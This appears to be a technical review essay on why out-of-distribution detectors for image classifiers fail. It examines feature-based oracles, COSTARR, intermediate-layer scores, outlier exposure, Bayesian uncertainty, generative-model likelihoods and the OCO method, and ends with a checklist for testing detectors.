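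The colour directions that Anthony and colleagues removed did carry over from colour charts to ink. But charts and ink are both coloured additions to skin photographs, so they are more alike than patterns and plants are. Selecting directions may work when one knows roughly how an input will be unusual.

Methods that adjust the distance using only ID data have had mixed results. Li and colleagues tested ViM and Relative Mahalanobis, which subtracts a distance that ignores class. Both detected ImageNet-OOD better than the plain Mahalanobis score for the ResNets, but did about the same or worse for the vision transformers. The Mahalanobis score with selected directions beat both methods in every case.

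A model that fits the known features more accurately isn't necessarily better at detecting unknown ones. In a related experiment, Li and colleagues gradually replaced the covariance matrix of a ResNet-50's features with the identity matrix, which weights all directions equally. As they did so, the fit to the in-distribution features worsened, but detection of ImageNet-OOD images steadily improved. Many of the directions that the usual scaling emphasises may be irrelevant to the unknown classes.

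### Dogs and cats with overlapping features

Some features do seem to lack the information needed to detect an unfamiliar input. Li and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on only three CIFAR-10 classes (airplanes, cats and trucks), which it classified with 95% accuracy. When they used the Mahalanobis score to detect dogs, the AUROC was 0.537, barely better than chance. They also plotted the features along the two directions with the most variance, and the dogs lay almost entirely on top of the cats.

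This example fits the same-features argument well. The network only had to tell cats from airplanes and trucks, and almost any feature that cats share with dogs would be enough for that. The feature could be low-level, such as fur, or semantic, such as having a face or four legs. So the example shows how a narrow set of classes can lead to overlapping features, but it doesn't show that the shared features are low-level.

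The plot also doesn't prove that the dogs were undetectable, because it shows only two of the network's 512 feature dimensions. An oracle, meaning a classifier trained on labelled cat and dog features, might have found a difference in the other 510, but Li and colleagues don't report one for this network.

### A non-linear oracle

Garrepalli had already run a non-linear version of the oracle test. A random forest, which combined the votes of 1,000 decision trees, learned to separate known from unknown classes using a ResNet-34's features. For CIFAR-10, six classes were known and four unknown. For CIFAR-100, 80 were known and 20 unknown.

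Garrepalli also trained a second network on all the classes, including the unknown ones, and fitted a new oracle to its features. This gives an idea of what the same architecture could have learned with the right training. These are the AUROCs:

| Detector | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| Highest logit, ordinary network | 0.776 | 0.717 |
| Oracle, ordinary network | 0.905 | 0.789 |
| Oracle, network trained on all classes | 0.987 | 0.809 |

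On CIFAR-10, the oracle scored 0.129 higher than the highest logit without any change to the network. Training on the unknown classes added another 0.082. By this measure, more of the missing performance was due to information that the logits didn't use than to information that the network hadn't learned.

The CIFAR-100 results are harder to interpret. Training on the unknown classes added only 0.020, and the oracle still had an error of 0.191. Missing features for the unknown classes can't explain that error, since the oracle had trained on those classes. Garrepalli's CIFAR-100 networks classified only about 56% of images correctly, so they may have been poor at telling any of the classes apart.

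A random forest doesn't give a true upper limit either. Garrepalli also trained forests that had to name the known class as well as recognise unknown inputs. On CIFAR-100, this version did slightly better than the simpler one, with an AUROC of 0.803 on the ordinary network's features. On CIFAR-10 it often did much worse, scoring 0.851 on one set of features where the simpler forest scored 0.983. Because both forests used the same features, a low oracle score can be due to a weak oracle rather than a lack of information in the features.

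That set of features came from a network trained to reconstruct the image as well as classify it. Adding reconstruction to ordinary training raised the oracle's AUROC on CIFAR-10 from 0.905 to 0.983, but raised the highest logit's AUROC only from 0.776 to 0.787. The network's features contained much more information about the unknown classes, but its logits barely reflected it.

General-purpose outlier detectors didn't find this information on their own. One that compares each input with its nearest neighbours had an AUROC of 0.443 on the ordinary CIFAR-10 features, which is worse than chance. The oracle, by contrast, had learned from labelled images of the unknown classes it later had to detect.

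Garrepalli suggests that detection gets harder with more known classes because a new class is then more likely to share features with one of them. Dietterich and Guyer found that training on 80 additional classes improved detection, but their detector still had only ten known classes, and the additional ones only helped the network learn better features. More classes may both improve the features and give an unknown object more chances to resemble something known.

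### Small weights in the final layer

A class's logit is the sum of the features, each multiplied by its weight for that class. Rabinowitz and colleagues suggest that logits lose information because, to separate known classes, the final layer gives many features a small weight for any particular class. An unusual value in one of these features then hardly changes that class's logit. Rabinowitz and colleagues found that every feature had a high weight for at least one class, so the network does use these features, but for other classes. The seed feature in the fruit classifier, by contrast, had a weight of zero for both classes.

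Their detector, COSTARR, joins the features $h(x)$ and the weighted products for class $j$ into a single vector, $C_j(x) = (h(x),\, w_j \odot h(x))$, where $\odot$ multiplies the two vectors entry by entry. It compares this vector with its average $\mu_j$ over correctly classified training images of the predicted class:

$$s(x) = \lambda(x)\cdot\frac{1+\cos(C_j(x), \mu_j)}{2}$$

Here $\lambda(x)$ is the highest logit, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1.

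Suppose a class has weights of 1 and 0.1 on two features, and its typical members have the features $(2, 0)$. An unknown input has the features $(2, 5)$. Its logit is 2.5, compared with 2 for a typical member, so ranking by the highest logit would treat the unknown input as more familiar. But the cosine falls from 1 to 0.49. If logits run from 0 to 4, the typical member scores 0.50 and the unknown input 0.47, so the typical member correctly ranks as more familiar.

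Rabinowitz and colleagues show a similar case with Hiera, a recent vision transformer. They compared 40 images of one ImageNet class with the 40 images from NINCO, the hand-checked dataset, that the network most confidently assigned to that class. The average logit was 8.959 for the ImageNet images and 8.143 for the NINCO images, while the average COSTARR scores were 0.647 and 0.369. The gap is proportionally much larger for COSTARR, but the two scores have different scales, so judging which one separates the groups better would also require knowing how much each varies within a group.

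The broader tests are more informative. Rabinowitz and colleagues measured how often a network accepts a known image and labels it correctly, averaged over all possible rates of accepting unknown images. A higher score is better, and the score can't exceed the network's accuracy. The table shows results with NINCO as the unknown images. ConvNeXt V2 is a recent convolutional network.

| Information used | ResNet-50 | ConvNeXt V2 | Hiera |
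|---|---|---|---|
| Highest logit | 0.625 | 0.735 | 0.706 |
| MSP | 0.664 | 0.754 | 0.760 |
| Weighted products only | 0.365 | 0.772 | 0.807 |
| Features only | 0.681 | 0.773 | 0.809 |
| Products and features | 0.690 | 0.775 | 0.809 |
| Products, features and logit (COSTARR) | 0.699 | 0.782 | 0.812 |

COSTARR did best for every network, without any retraining. Whatever it gained must have come from information that was already in the features.

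The table gives less support to the idea that small weights cause the loss. For Hiera, the weighted products alone reached 0.807, almost as much as the unweighted features, even though the products include all the small weights. The highest logit, which is the sum of these products plus a constant, reached only 0.706. So most of the loss seems to occur when the final layer adds the products, because an unusually high product can then offset an unusually low one. For ResNet-50, the weighted products did far worse than the features, as expected if small weights are the cause. However, the versions without the logit also choose the class differently, so wrong labels may account for part of each difference.

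Li and colleagues tried a simpler combination, adding the normalised Mahalanobis score to the normalised MSP, but it worked less well. It helped some networks on Textures but had no clear advantage on iNaturalist or ImageNet-OOD. COSTARR's success may depend on comparing each input with the predicted class specifically, and on measuring the direction of the input's features instead of a distance scaled by their covariance.

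### Information in earlier layers

Each layer of a network computes its output from the previous layer's output, so a later layer can't contain information about the image that the pixels or an earlier layer lack. If the penultimate features of a dog and a cat are the same, an earlier layer may still distinguish them, but a detector has to find that difference among many irrelevant ones.

*Intermediate Layer Classifiers for OOD generalization* (2025) shows that earlier layers can be more useful than the last one for recognising known classes under changed conditions. Across six datasets, classifiers trained on a few labelled examples from the new conditions were generally more accurate with the best intermediate layer than with the penultimate one. Retraining only the last layer, as Kirichenko and colleagues did, therefore can't recover everything that the network computes in its earlier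 layers. But these experiments measured how accurately the classifiers labelled known classes, after training on examples from the new conditions.

Abdelzad, Czarnecki and colleagues built a detector on an early layer in *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs in Deep Neural Networks Using an Early-Layer Output* (2019). For each channel, they averaged the size of the activations over the image, then trained a one-class support vector machine, which learns a boundary around the known data, on these averages. For a ResNet trained on CIFAR-10, with smaller versions of photographs from 200 ImageNet classes as OOD images, the detector had an AUROC of 0.983 and an FPR95 of 8%, compared with 0.877 and 36% for MSP.

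This large improvement doesn't establish that the network discards most of what a detector needs, because it may partly reflect differences in the images' appearance. Abdelzad and colleagues shrank the OOD photographs to 32 by 32 pixels themselves, which can leave characteristic traces in the fine detail. An early layer could pick up these traces without containing anything about the new classes. The other OOD datasets were shrunken scenes, house numbers and random noise, which also look different from CIFAR-10. Abdelzad and colleagues didn't test the CIFAR-10 network on CIFAR-100, where differences in appearance would have helped less. They also used an OOD dataset to choose the layer, although four different datasets led to the same choice.

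Guglielmo and Masana (2025), in *Leveraging Intermediate Representations for Better Out-of-Distribution Detection*, did include CIFAR-100. They calculated an energy score from the activations of every layer in a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10. An oracle then picked the best hidden layer for each OOD dataset. They also tried to combine all the layers without using OOD data, by measuring how far an input's set of energies was from those of the training images. These are the AUROCs:

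| OOD images | Energy of the logits | Best hidden layer (oracle) | All layers, Mahalanobis | All layers, nearest neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 0.864 | 0.882 | 0.660 | 0.837 |
| TinyImageNet (200 ImageNet classes) | 0.888 | 0.923 | 0.670 | 0.865 |
| Places365 (scenes) | 0.893 | 0.921 | 0.637 | 0.860 |
| Textures | 0.895 | 0.935 | 0.933 | 0.875 |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 0.918 | 0.985 | 0.943 | 0.896 |
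| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 0.943 | 0.999 | 0.991 | 0.928 |

The best hidden layer improved the AUROC by 0.067 for house numbers but by only 0.018 for CIFAR-100. Even these gains are optimistic, because picking the best of many layers produces some improvement by luck. The oracle also used information about whether OOD images had higher or lower energy in each layer, which varied across layers.

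Without the oracle, the Mahalanobis combination beat the logits on patterns, house numbers and digits, but did far worse than them on the three sets of photographs of ordinary objects and scenes. The nearest-neighbour combination did worse than the logits on every dataset. So the hidden layers contain a lot of information about unusual appearance that the logits lose. They seem to help much less with new classes that look like the known ones, which are the cases that shared low-level cues are mainly meant to explain.

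Results with larger photographs support the same conclusion. *Catalyst* (2026) computes a scaling factor from activation statistics in an ImageNet ResNet-50. The factor's values for ID and OOD images overlapped heavily in the early and middle stages, and only the last stage separated them better. The paper attributes this to early layers detecting edges, textures and patches of colour, which all natural photographs contain. However, the factor is a single number, so the full sets of features could still differ where its values overlap. *Mysteries of the Deep* (2025) tested several architectures without additional training and found that most detected OOD images best near the final layer. Using a single intermediate layer instead brought small and inconsistent gains at best.

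## Remedies as tests of the explanation

If a detector accepts unfamiliar inputs because the network lacks the cues that distinguish them from known ones, supplying those cues should make it accept fewer. Each remedy for OOD detection can therefore test the explanation. Few remedies isolate the effect of the missing cues, though, because most change several things at once, such as the training images, the loss and the network. Colour jitter, for example, made black ink easier to detect but also reduced the classifier's accuracy.

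### Training on examples of outliers

The most direct remedy is to show the network some unfamiliar images during training. Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich (2018) proposed this in *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure*. Alongside the labelled images, the network sees outliers, which are images from none of the $K$ known classes, and learns to be unsure about them. The loss is

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{ID}}\left[-\log p_y(x)\right] + \lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{outliers}}\left[-\frac{1}{K}\sum_{c=1}^{K}\log p_c(x')\right]$$

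The first term is the usual cross-entropy. The second is lowest when the network gives every class the same probability, $1/K$, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of this second term.

This can restart learning that has stopped under ordinary training. Suppose the fruit classifier measures only redness, strawberries and limes are equally common, every outlier is a fire engine as red as a strawberry, and $\lambda = 0.5$. The network must then give strawberries and fire engines the same output, and the loss is lowest when it assigns "strawberry" a probability of 0.75 for both. The network is now less confident about strawberries and still can't tell them from fire engines. To lower the loss further, it has to learn another cue, such as seeds.

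In Hendrycks and colleagues' tests, outlier exposure with random web images raised the average AUROC of the maximum softmax probability from 0.893 to 0.978 for a CIFAR-10 network and from 0.731 to 0.879 for a CIFAR-100 network. The test images came from other datasets. A network trained on house numbers even got better at detecting emojis, although its outliers were natural images.

A network trained with outliers may learn a simple cue for them instead of a better description of the known classes. When Hendrycks and colleagues used noisy images as outliers, the network quickly memorised the noise's statistical pattern and detected other OOD images no better than before. With text, the outliers worked less well until the researchers made them look more like the training data, probably because the network could otherwise recognise them by a simple cue. These results support the idea that training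 favours simple cues, since training with outliers helped less, or not at all, when such a cue was enough to identify them.

The variety of classes used for exposure also matters. A CIFAR-10 network exposed to 10 classes from CIFAR-100 had an average area under the precision-recall curve of 78.5%. With 30 classes, the average rose to 85.1%, and adding more classes barely raised it further.

Li and colleagues found a larger drawback to outlier exposure when they trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with small ImageNet photographs as outliers. Detection improved on most of six datasets with new classes, but not on MNIST's handwritten digits. If the network had learned what its known classes look like, it should have become better at rejecting digits too, so it probably learned something specific to the outliers.

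The network also became less accurate on ordinary CIFAR-10 images, and its accuracy on known classes with a changed appearance fell by over 10%. The network may have learned to treat the look of ImageNet photographs as a sign of an outlier, because the outliers were ImageNet photographs and two of the three test collections also contain them. That can't explain the drop on the third collection, which consists of damaged CIFAR-10 images. The training procedure may also matter. Hendrycks and colleagues adapted a trained network for only ten epochs and chose $\lambda$ so that accuracy hardly changed, whereas Li and colleagues used outliers throughout 100 epochs of training.

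### A class for everything else

Another option is to add a "none of these" class and train the network to assign outliers to it. Li and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 to tell keyboards from porcupines, using cups and skyscrapers as examples of the extra class. When they tested it on the other classes in CIFAR-100, it put bottles and cans in the extra class, but not hamsters and mice.

The explanation based on simple cues predicts this result. An outlier discourages the network from relying on a cue only if the outlier shares that cue with a known class. Neither cups nor skyscrapers have fur, so a network could recognise porcupines by their fur alone and still classify all its training images correctly, but it would then label a hamster as a porcupine.

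But hamsters and porcupines are also both rodents, with faces and legs, so the network may have relied on something less superficial than fur. A photograph of a fur rug would be a better test, because it shows fur without the animal. Li and colleagues also used a language model to measure how similar two classes are from their names, which may not match how similar the images look. "Mouse", for example, often appears near "keyboard" in text because it also means a computer device.

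### Uncertainty about the model

Ensembles and Bayesian methods are supposed to detect unfamiliar inputs without any outliers. They consider many models that fit the training data and check whether these models agree. The total uncertainty about a label splits into two parts:

$$H\big(\mathbb{E}_\theta[p_\theta(y|x)]\big) = \mathbb{E}_\theta\big[H(p_\theta(y|x))\big] + I(y;\theta)$$

Here $H$ is entropy and $\theta$ stands for a model's weights. The first term on the right, called aleatoric uncertainty, measures how uncertain the individual models' predictions are. The second, called epistemic uncertainty, measures how much those predictions disagree. If one network gives "strawberry" a probability of 0.98 and another gives it 0.02, the total uncertainty is 1 bit, of which 0.14 bits come from the individual predictions and 0.86 from their disagreement. If both networks give 0.98, the disagreement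 is zero.

Li and colleagues object that disagreement between models shrinks as the amount of ID data grows, because fewer models fit the data. With unlimited ID data, a Bayesian method would be certain of its model and would detect no unfamiliar inputs, even though they would be just as common. They demonstrated this by fitting a Bayesian last layer to features from an ImageNet-trained ResNet-18 to separate airplanes, dogs and trucks. With more training data, the range of plausible weights narrowed and detection got worse, until it was about as poor as with a single best-fitting layer.

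A linear regression shows how fast this happens, and also where the argument has a gap. Suppose the features are uncorrelated, and both the noise and the initial uncertainty about each weight have a variance of 1. After $N$ examples, the remaining variance of a weight is

$$\text{Var}(w) = \frac{1}{1+Nm}$$

where $m$ is the average squared value of that feature in the training data. For $m = 1$, the variance is 0.0099 after 100 examples and 0.0001 after 10,000. But if a feature is always zero in the training data, then $m = 0$ and the variance remains 1 however much data there is. A Bayesian method could still notice an input that activates such a feature.

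This exception doesn't help with shared cues. A fire engine activates the redness feature, and the strawberries have already settled the weight on redness.

Ensembles can also fail with little data if all their members rely on the same simple cue, as in Shah and colleagues' experiments. *Evading the Simplicity Bias* (2021) reports a similar result for collages that contained an MNIST digit and harder pictures. All 32 networks trained from different random starting points relied on the digit.

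### Training networks to use different cues

As a remedy, *Evading the Simplicity Bias* trains a set of similar networks together and penalizes them when their outputs respond to the same changes in the input. If one network relies on the digit, another can avoid the penalty by relying on a harder picture. With the penalty, networks learned complex cues that ordinary training had ignored, so the images contained usable alternatives.

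The paper's subtitle refers to better "OOD generalization", which means labelling known classes correctly under changed conditions. The experiments don't test whether the networks can detect new classes, so they support the claim that training neglects complex cues but not that this neglect causes detectors to fail.

Suppose a detector averages the outputs of two networks, one that tells strawberries from limes by colour and another that uses whether seeds are visible on the surface. A fire engine is red but has no seeds, so the colour network labels it a strawberry and the seed network labels it a lime. Their average probability for "strawberry" is near 0.5, so the detector rejects the fire engine. A green frog also has no seeds, so both networks would label it a lime and the detector would accept it. Using more cues helps only when the unfamiliar object combines them in a way that no known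 class does.

### Larger networks and more pretraining

Networks trained on more varied images should learn more of the missing cues, and they do detect out-of-distribution inputs better. Li and colleagues tested DINOv2 ViT-G/14, a very large vision transformer pretrained without labels on images from the internet. When they used the highest logit as the score, it accepted 45% of ImageNet-OOD images as in-distribution, compared with 80% for an ordinary ResNet-50.

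Even so, the oracle, trained on labelled ID and OOD features, had over 5% error, and no ordinary score did as well. Selecting the most useful directions for the Mahalanobis score closed much of the gap, so the larger network had learned cues that the usual scores didn't pick out.

Li and colleagues compared 54 networks and found that more accurate ones were generally better at detecting new classes. Networks pretrained on ImageNet-21K did especially well on ImageNet-OOD relative to their accuracy. But ImageNet-OOD is drawn from ImageNet-21K, so these networks had already trained on the classes that were supposed to be new. Their results therefore can't show how well a detector handles new objects. They are more useful as a test of the explanation, because they suggest that a network detects a class better once it has had a reason to learn that class's cues.

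More pretraining doesn't help every detector. Dai, Chen and Yu (2026), in *Mitigating Simplicity Bias in OOD Detection through Object Co-occurrence Analysis*, compared ten methods on a transformer trained on ImageNet and on a DINOv2 transformer of similar size. The energy score's average AUROC over five OOD datasets was lower with DINOv2 (0.806) than with the ImageNet transformer (0.820). The average for FDBD, a score based on the features' distance from the boundaries between classes, was higher with DINOv2 (0.852, compared with 0.839). On SSB-hard, whose 980 classes closely resemble ImageNet's, six of the ten methods did worse with DINOv2.

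### Looking for unusual combinations of objects

Dai and colleagues developed one of these ten methods, OCO, specifically to counter simplicity bias. They argue that an ordinary network may recognise a dog from a few distinctive parts and ignore a shark next to it. OCO divides the image into objects and checks whether they usually appear together.

It does this with slot attention, which summarises an image in a fixed number of vectors called slots. Dai and colleagues use six. The slots compete for each part of the image, so ideally one slot describes the dog, another the shark and another the water. A classifier then computes class scores for each slot, and the sum of these scores determines the image's label. A second loss trains the slots to keep enough information to reconstruct the network's original features.

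After training, Dai and colleagues record which combinations of classes the slots produced on the training images, and how many slots each class had. The score for a new image depends on its own combination:

- If all the slots name the same class, the score is the top probability for the whole image multiplied by the highest probability from any single slot.
- If the slots name several classes in a combination that occurred in training, the score combines the probability $a$ of the main class with the probability $b$ of another class as $1-(1-a)(1-b)$. With more than two classes, the method averages over the others.
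- If the combination never occurred in training, the score is the highest probability from any single slot.

For instance, suppose the most confident slot gives the main class a probability of 0.9. If a second class has a probability of 0.6, the image scores 0.96 if the combination is known and 0.90 if it is new. If instead all the slots agree and the top probability for the whole image is 0.95, the score is 0.86. A new combination therefore gets no bonus, but it can still score higher than an image whose slots all agree.

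The combinations carry information. About 55% of ordinary test images had a known combination of several classes, while 68% of the iNaturalist images had a new one. Across the five OOD datasets, OCO's average AUROC was 2.10 percentage points higher than that of the runner-up, FDBD, with the ImageNet transformer, and 0.71 points higher than that of OODD, another recent method, with DINOv2. On SSB-hard with DINOv2, however, OCO had a lower AUROC than OODD (0.721 versus 0.762), although Dai and colleagues present OCO as particularly useful for new classes that resemble known ones.

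Nothing in the paper isolates simplicity bias as the cause of the errors. Dai and colleagues didn't vary how simple a cue was or measure which cues the networks used before and after. They did test the two parts of their method separately, using 200 ImageNet classes as the known ones:

| Reconstruction loss | Combination-based score | Average AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| No | No | 0.908 |
| No | Yes | 0.894 |
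| Yes | No | 0.928 |
| Yes | Yes | 0.937 |

Most of the gain came from the reconstruction loss. The combination-based score added about one point with that loss and made detection worse without it. A reconstruction loss forces a network to keep information that it doesn't need for the labels, so this result fits the idea that missing cues cause errors. Garrepalli's networks also retained more information about unknown classes when they had to reconstruct their inputs. But the loss also helps the slots separate objects, which could improve detection for other reasons.

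In the paper's clearest illustration, the dog and the shark, confidence in the image fell from 52.9% with the ordinary method to 20.8% with slots. This is only one picture, though, and ImageNet includes several kinds of shark, so whether the shark is unknown depends on which classes the network was trained on.

### Scoring what the network can't explain

Dietterich and Guyer proposed that detectors respond to missing familiar features and ignore new ones. Sivaprasad and Fritz (2023), in *Don't Miss Out on Novelty*, tried to supply the missing half. They used B-cos networks, whose calculation for any given image reduces to a single linear function. The weights of that function point towards the parts of the image that the network responded to. If these weights are $w(x)$, the novelty score is

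$$1 - \cos\big(w(x), x\big)$$

A high score means that much of the image had no counterpart in the network's calculation. Sivaprasad and Fritz add this score to an ordinary one based on the distance to known images in feature space. In one of their examples, rockets are the known class and airplanes are unknown. The two have similar features, so distance alone misses some airplanes.

They report an average AUROC of 0.953 over eight datasets, compared with 0.938 for the next best method, but the eight figures in their table average 0.946, which would halve the gain. Their method was slightly worse than its closest competitor on photographs of cars. They also chose the layer at which to calculate novelty according to whether they expected damaged objects, very different classes or similar ones, which requires some idea of what the unfamiliar inputs will be. The results are compatible with the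 familiarity hypothesis, but they are not strong evidence for it because the improvement is too small and the networks differ too much.

### Modelling the images instead of the labels

Unlike a classifier, a generative model learns $p(x)$, how probable each image is, so rejecting images with a low probability seems natural. If detectors relied on low-level cues because of the labels, a model trained without labels might avoid the problem.

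Flagging inputs to which a generative model assigns low likelihood does not reliably detect out-of-distribution images. Hendrycks and colleagues trained PixelCNN++, which predicts each pixel from the ones before it, on CIFAR-10 photographs. The model gave house numbers from SVHN a higher likelihood than the photographs in about 84% of pairs, for an AUROC of 0.158. On CIFAR-100 the AUROC was 0.524, close to chance. Li and colleagues cite Nalisnick and colleagues (2018) on the same failure. They also cite Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2020), who report that normalising flows, another type of generative model, tend to learn how neighbouring pixels are related and not what the image shows.

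House numbers mostly consist of smooth areas of similar colour, so their pixels are easy to predict from their neighbours. Even a perfect model of the training images can have this problem. Suppose an image is a list of 3,072 independent numbers (32 by 32 pixels in three colours) with an average of 0. They have a variance of 1 in the training images and 0.25 in the house numbers. Apart from a constant, the correct log-likelihood under the training distribution is

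$$\log p(x) = -\frac{1}{2}\sum_i x_i^2$$

This averages −1,536 for the training images and −384 for the house numbers. The model matches the distribution of the training images exactly, yet it assigns every house number a higher probability than any training image. The most probable image is plain grey, which would almost never appear in the training set.

One could also reject images whose likelihood is unusually high. Li and colleagues point out that the result then depends on which property one checks. For example, a plain grey image has a very unusual sum of squares but a normal average.

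As with models of a classifier's features, a better fit to the known images doesn't necessarily mean better detection. The best detector compares how probable an image is in the two distributions:

$$\frac{p(\text{OOD}|x)}{p(\text{ID}|x)} = \frac{p(x|\text{OOD})}{p(x|\text{ID})}\cdot\frac{p(\text{OOD})}{p(\text{ID})}$$

A model of the training images estimates only $p(x|\text{ID})$. In Li and colleagues' example, ID inputs are single numbers with an average of 0, OOD inputs average 2, and both have a standard deviation of 1. The correct ID model assigns the highest likelihood to 0 and equal likelihood to −2 and 2, and its AUROC is 0.855. A model centred on a very low number fits the ID data badly, but its AUROC is 0.921. It assigns higher likelihood to lower inputs, which is the best possible ranking here.

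Li and colleagues saw the same conflict in trained models. They fitted normalising flows of various sizes to photographs of faces and tested them on CIFAR-10. The flows with the poorest fit detected the CIFAR-10 images poorly, but beyond a certain point, detection got worse as the fit improved. A diffusion model trained on ImageNet detected iNaturalist photographs fairly well but failed badly on Textures. It could often reconstruct noisy pictures of textures accurately, even though it had never trained on them.

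The failures of generative models show that a detector can depend on low-level statistics even when it is trained without labels, so shortcuts between known classes can't explain these failures. A more likely reason is that most of the information in an image is fine detail, which therefore dominates its likelihood. Two epochs of outlier exposure raised PixelCNN++'s AUROC on house numbers from 0.158 to 0.758, so the bias isn't inevitable. However, a classifier and a generative model may accept house numbers for different reasons.

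### What to test before relying on a detector

Anyone choosing a supervised detector should first decide which unusual inputs it ought to accept. Kaur and colleagues suggest defining in-distribution by the images that the classifier is intended to handle, not only by those it was trained on. If a bird classifier should work in winter, a bird on snow belongs in the "accept" group even if every training photograph shows a bird on a tree. After that, several tests are worth running:

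1. Test new classes photographed in the same way as the known ones, and check by hand that none of them shows a known class. If the network is pretrained, also check that the "new" classes weren't in its pretraining data.
2. Test known classes with a changed appearance, and count how many correctly labelled images the detector rejects. A detector that rejects everything from a different camera can look excellent on a benchmark whose OOD images all come from different sources.
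3. Take unfamiliar images that the detector accepts and change one cue at a time, such as the colour or the background. Removing the object and keeping the background tests whether the detector needs the object at all.
4. If the method trains on outliers or uses them to choose its settings, test it on kinds of outliers that it hasn't encountered. For example, use household objects for tuning and animals for the test.
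5. Compare the method with the maximum softmax probability on the same network, over several training runs, and report each dataset separately. Check the classifier's accuracy again too, because outlier exposure can lower it.

The expected number of unfamiliar inputs also matters. OCO with DINOv2 had an average FPR95 of 38.7%. If a classifier with that detector received 10,000 images, 100 of which showed unknown objects, the detector would catch about 61 of the unknown objects and accept the other 39. It would also reject 495 of the 9,900 images of known objects, so only about one in nine of its rejections would be correct.
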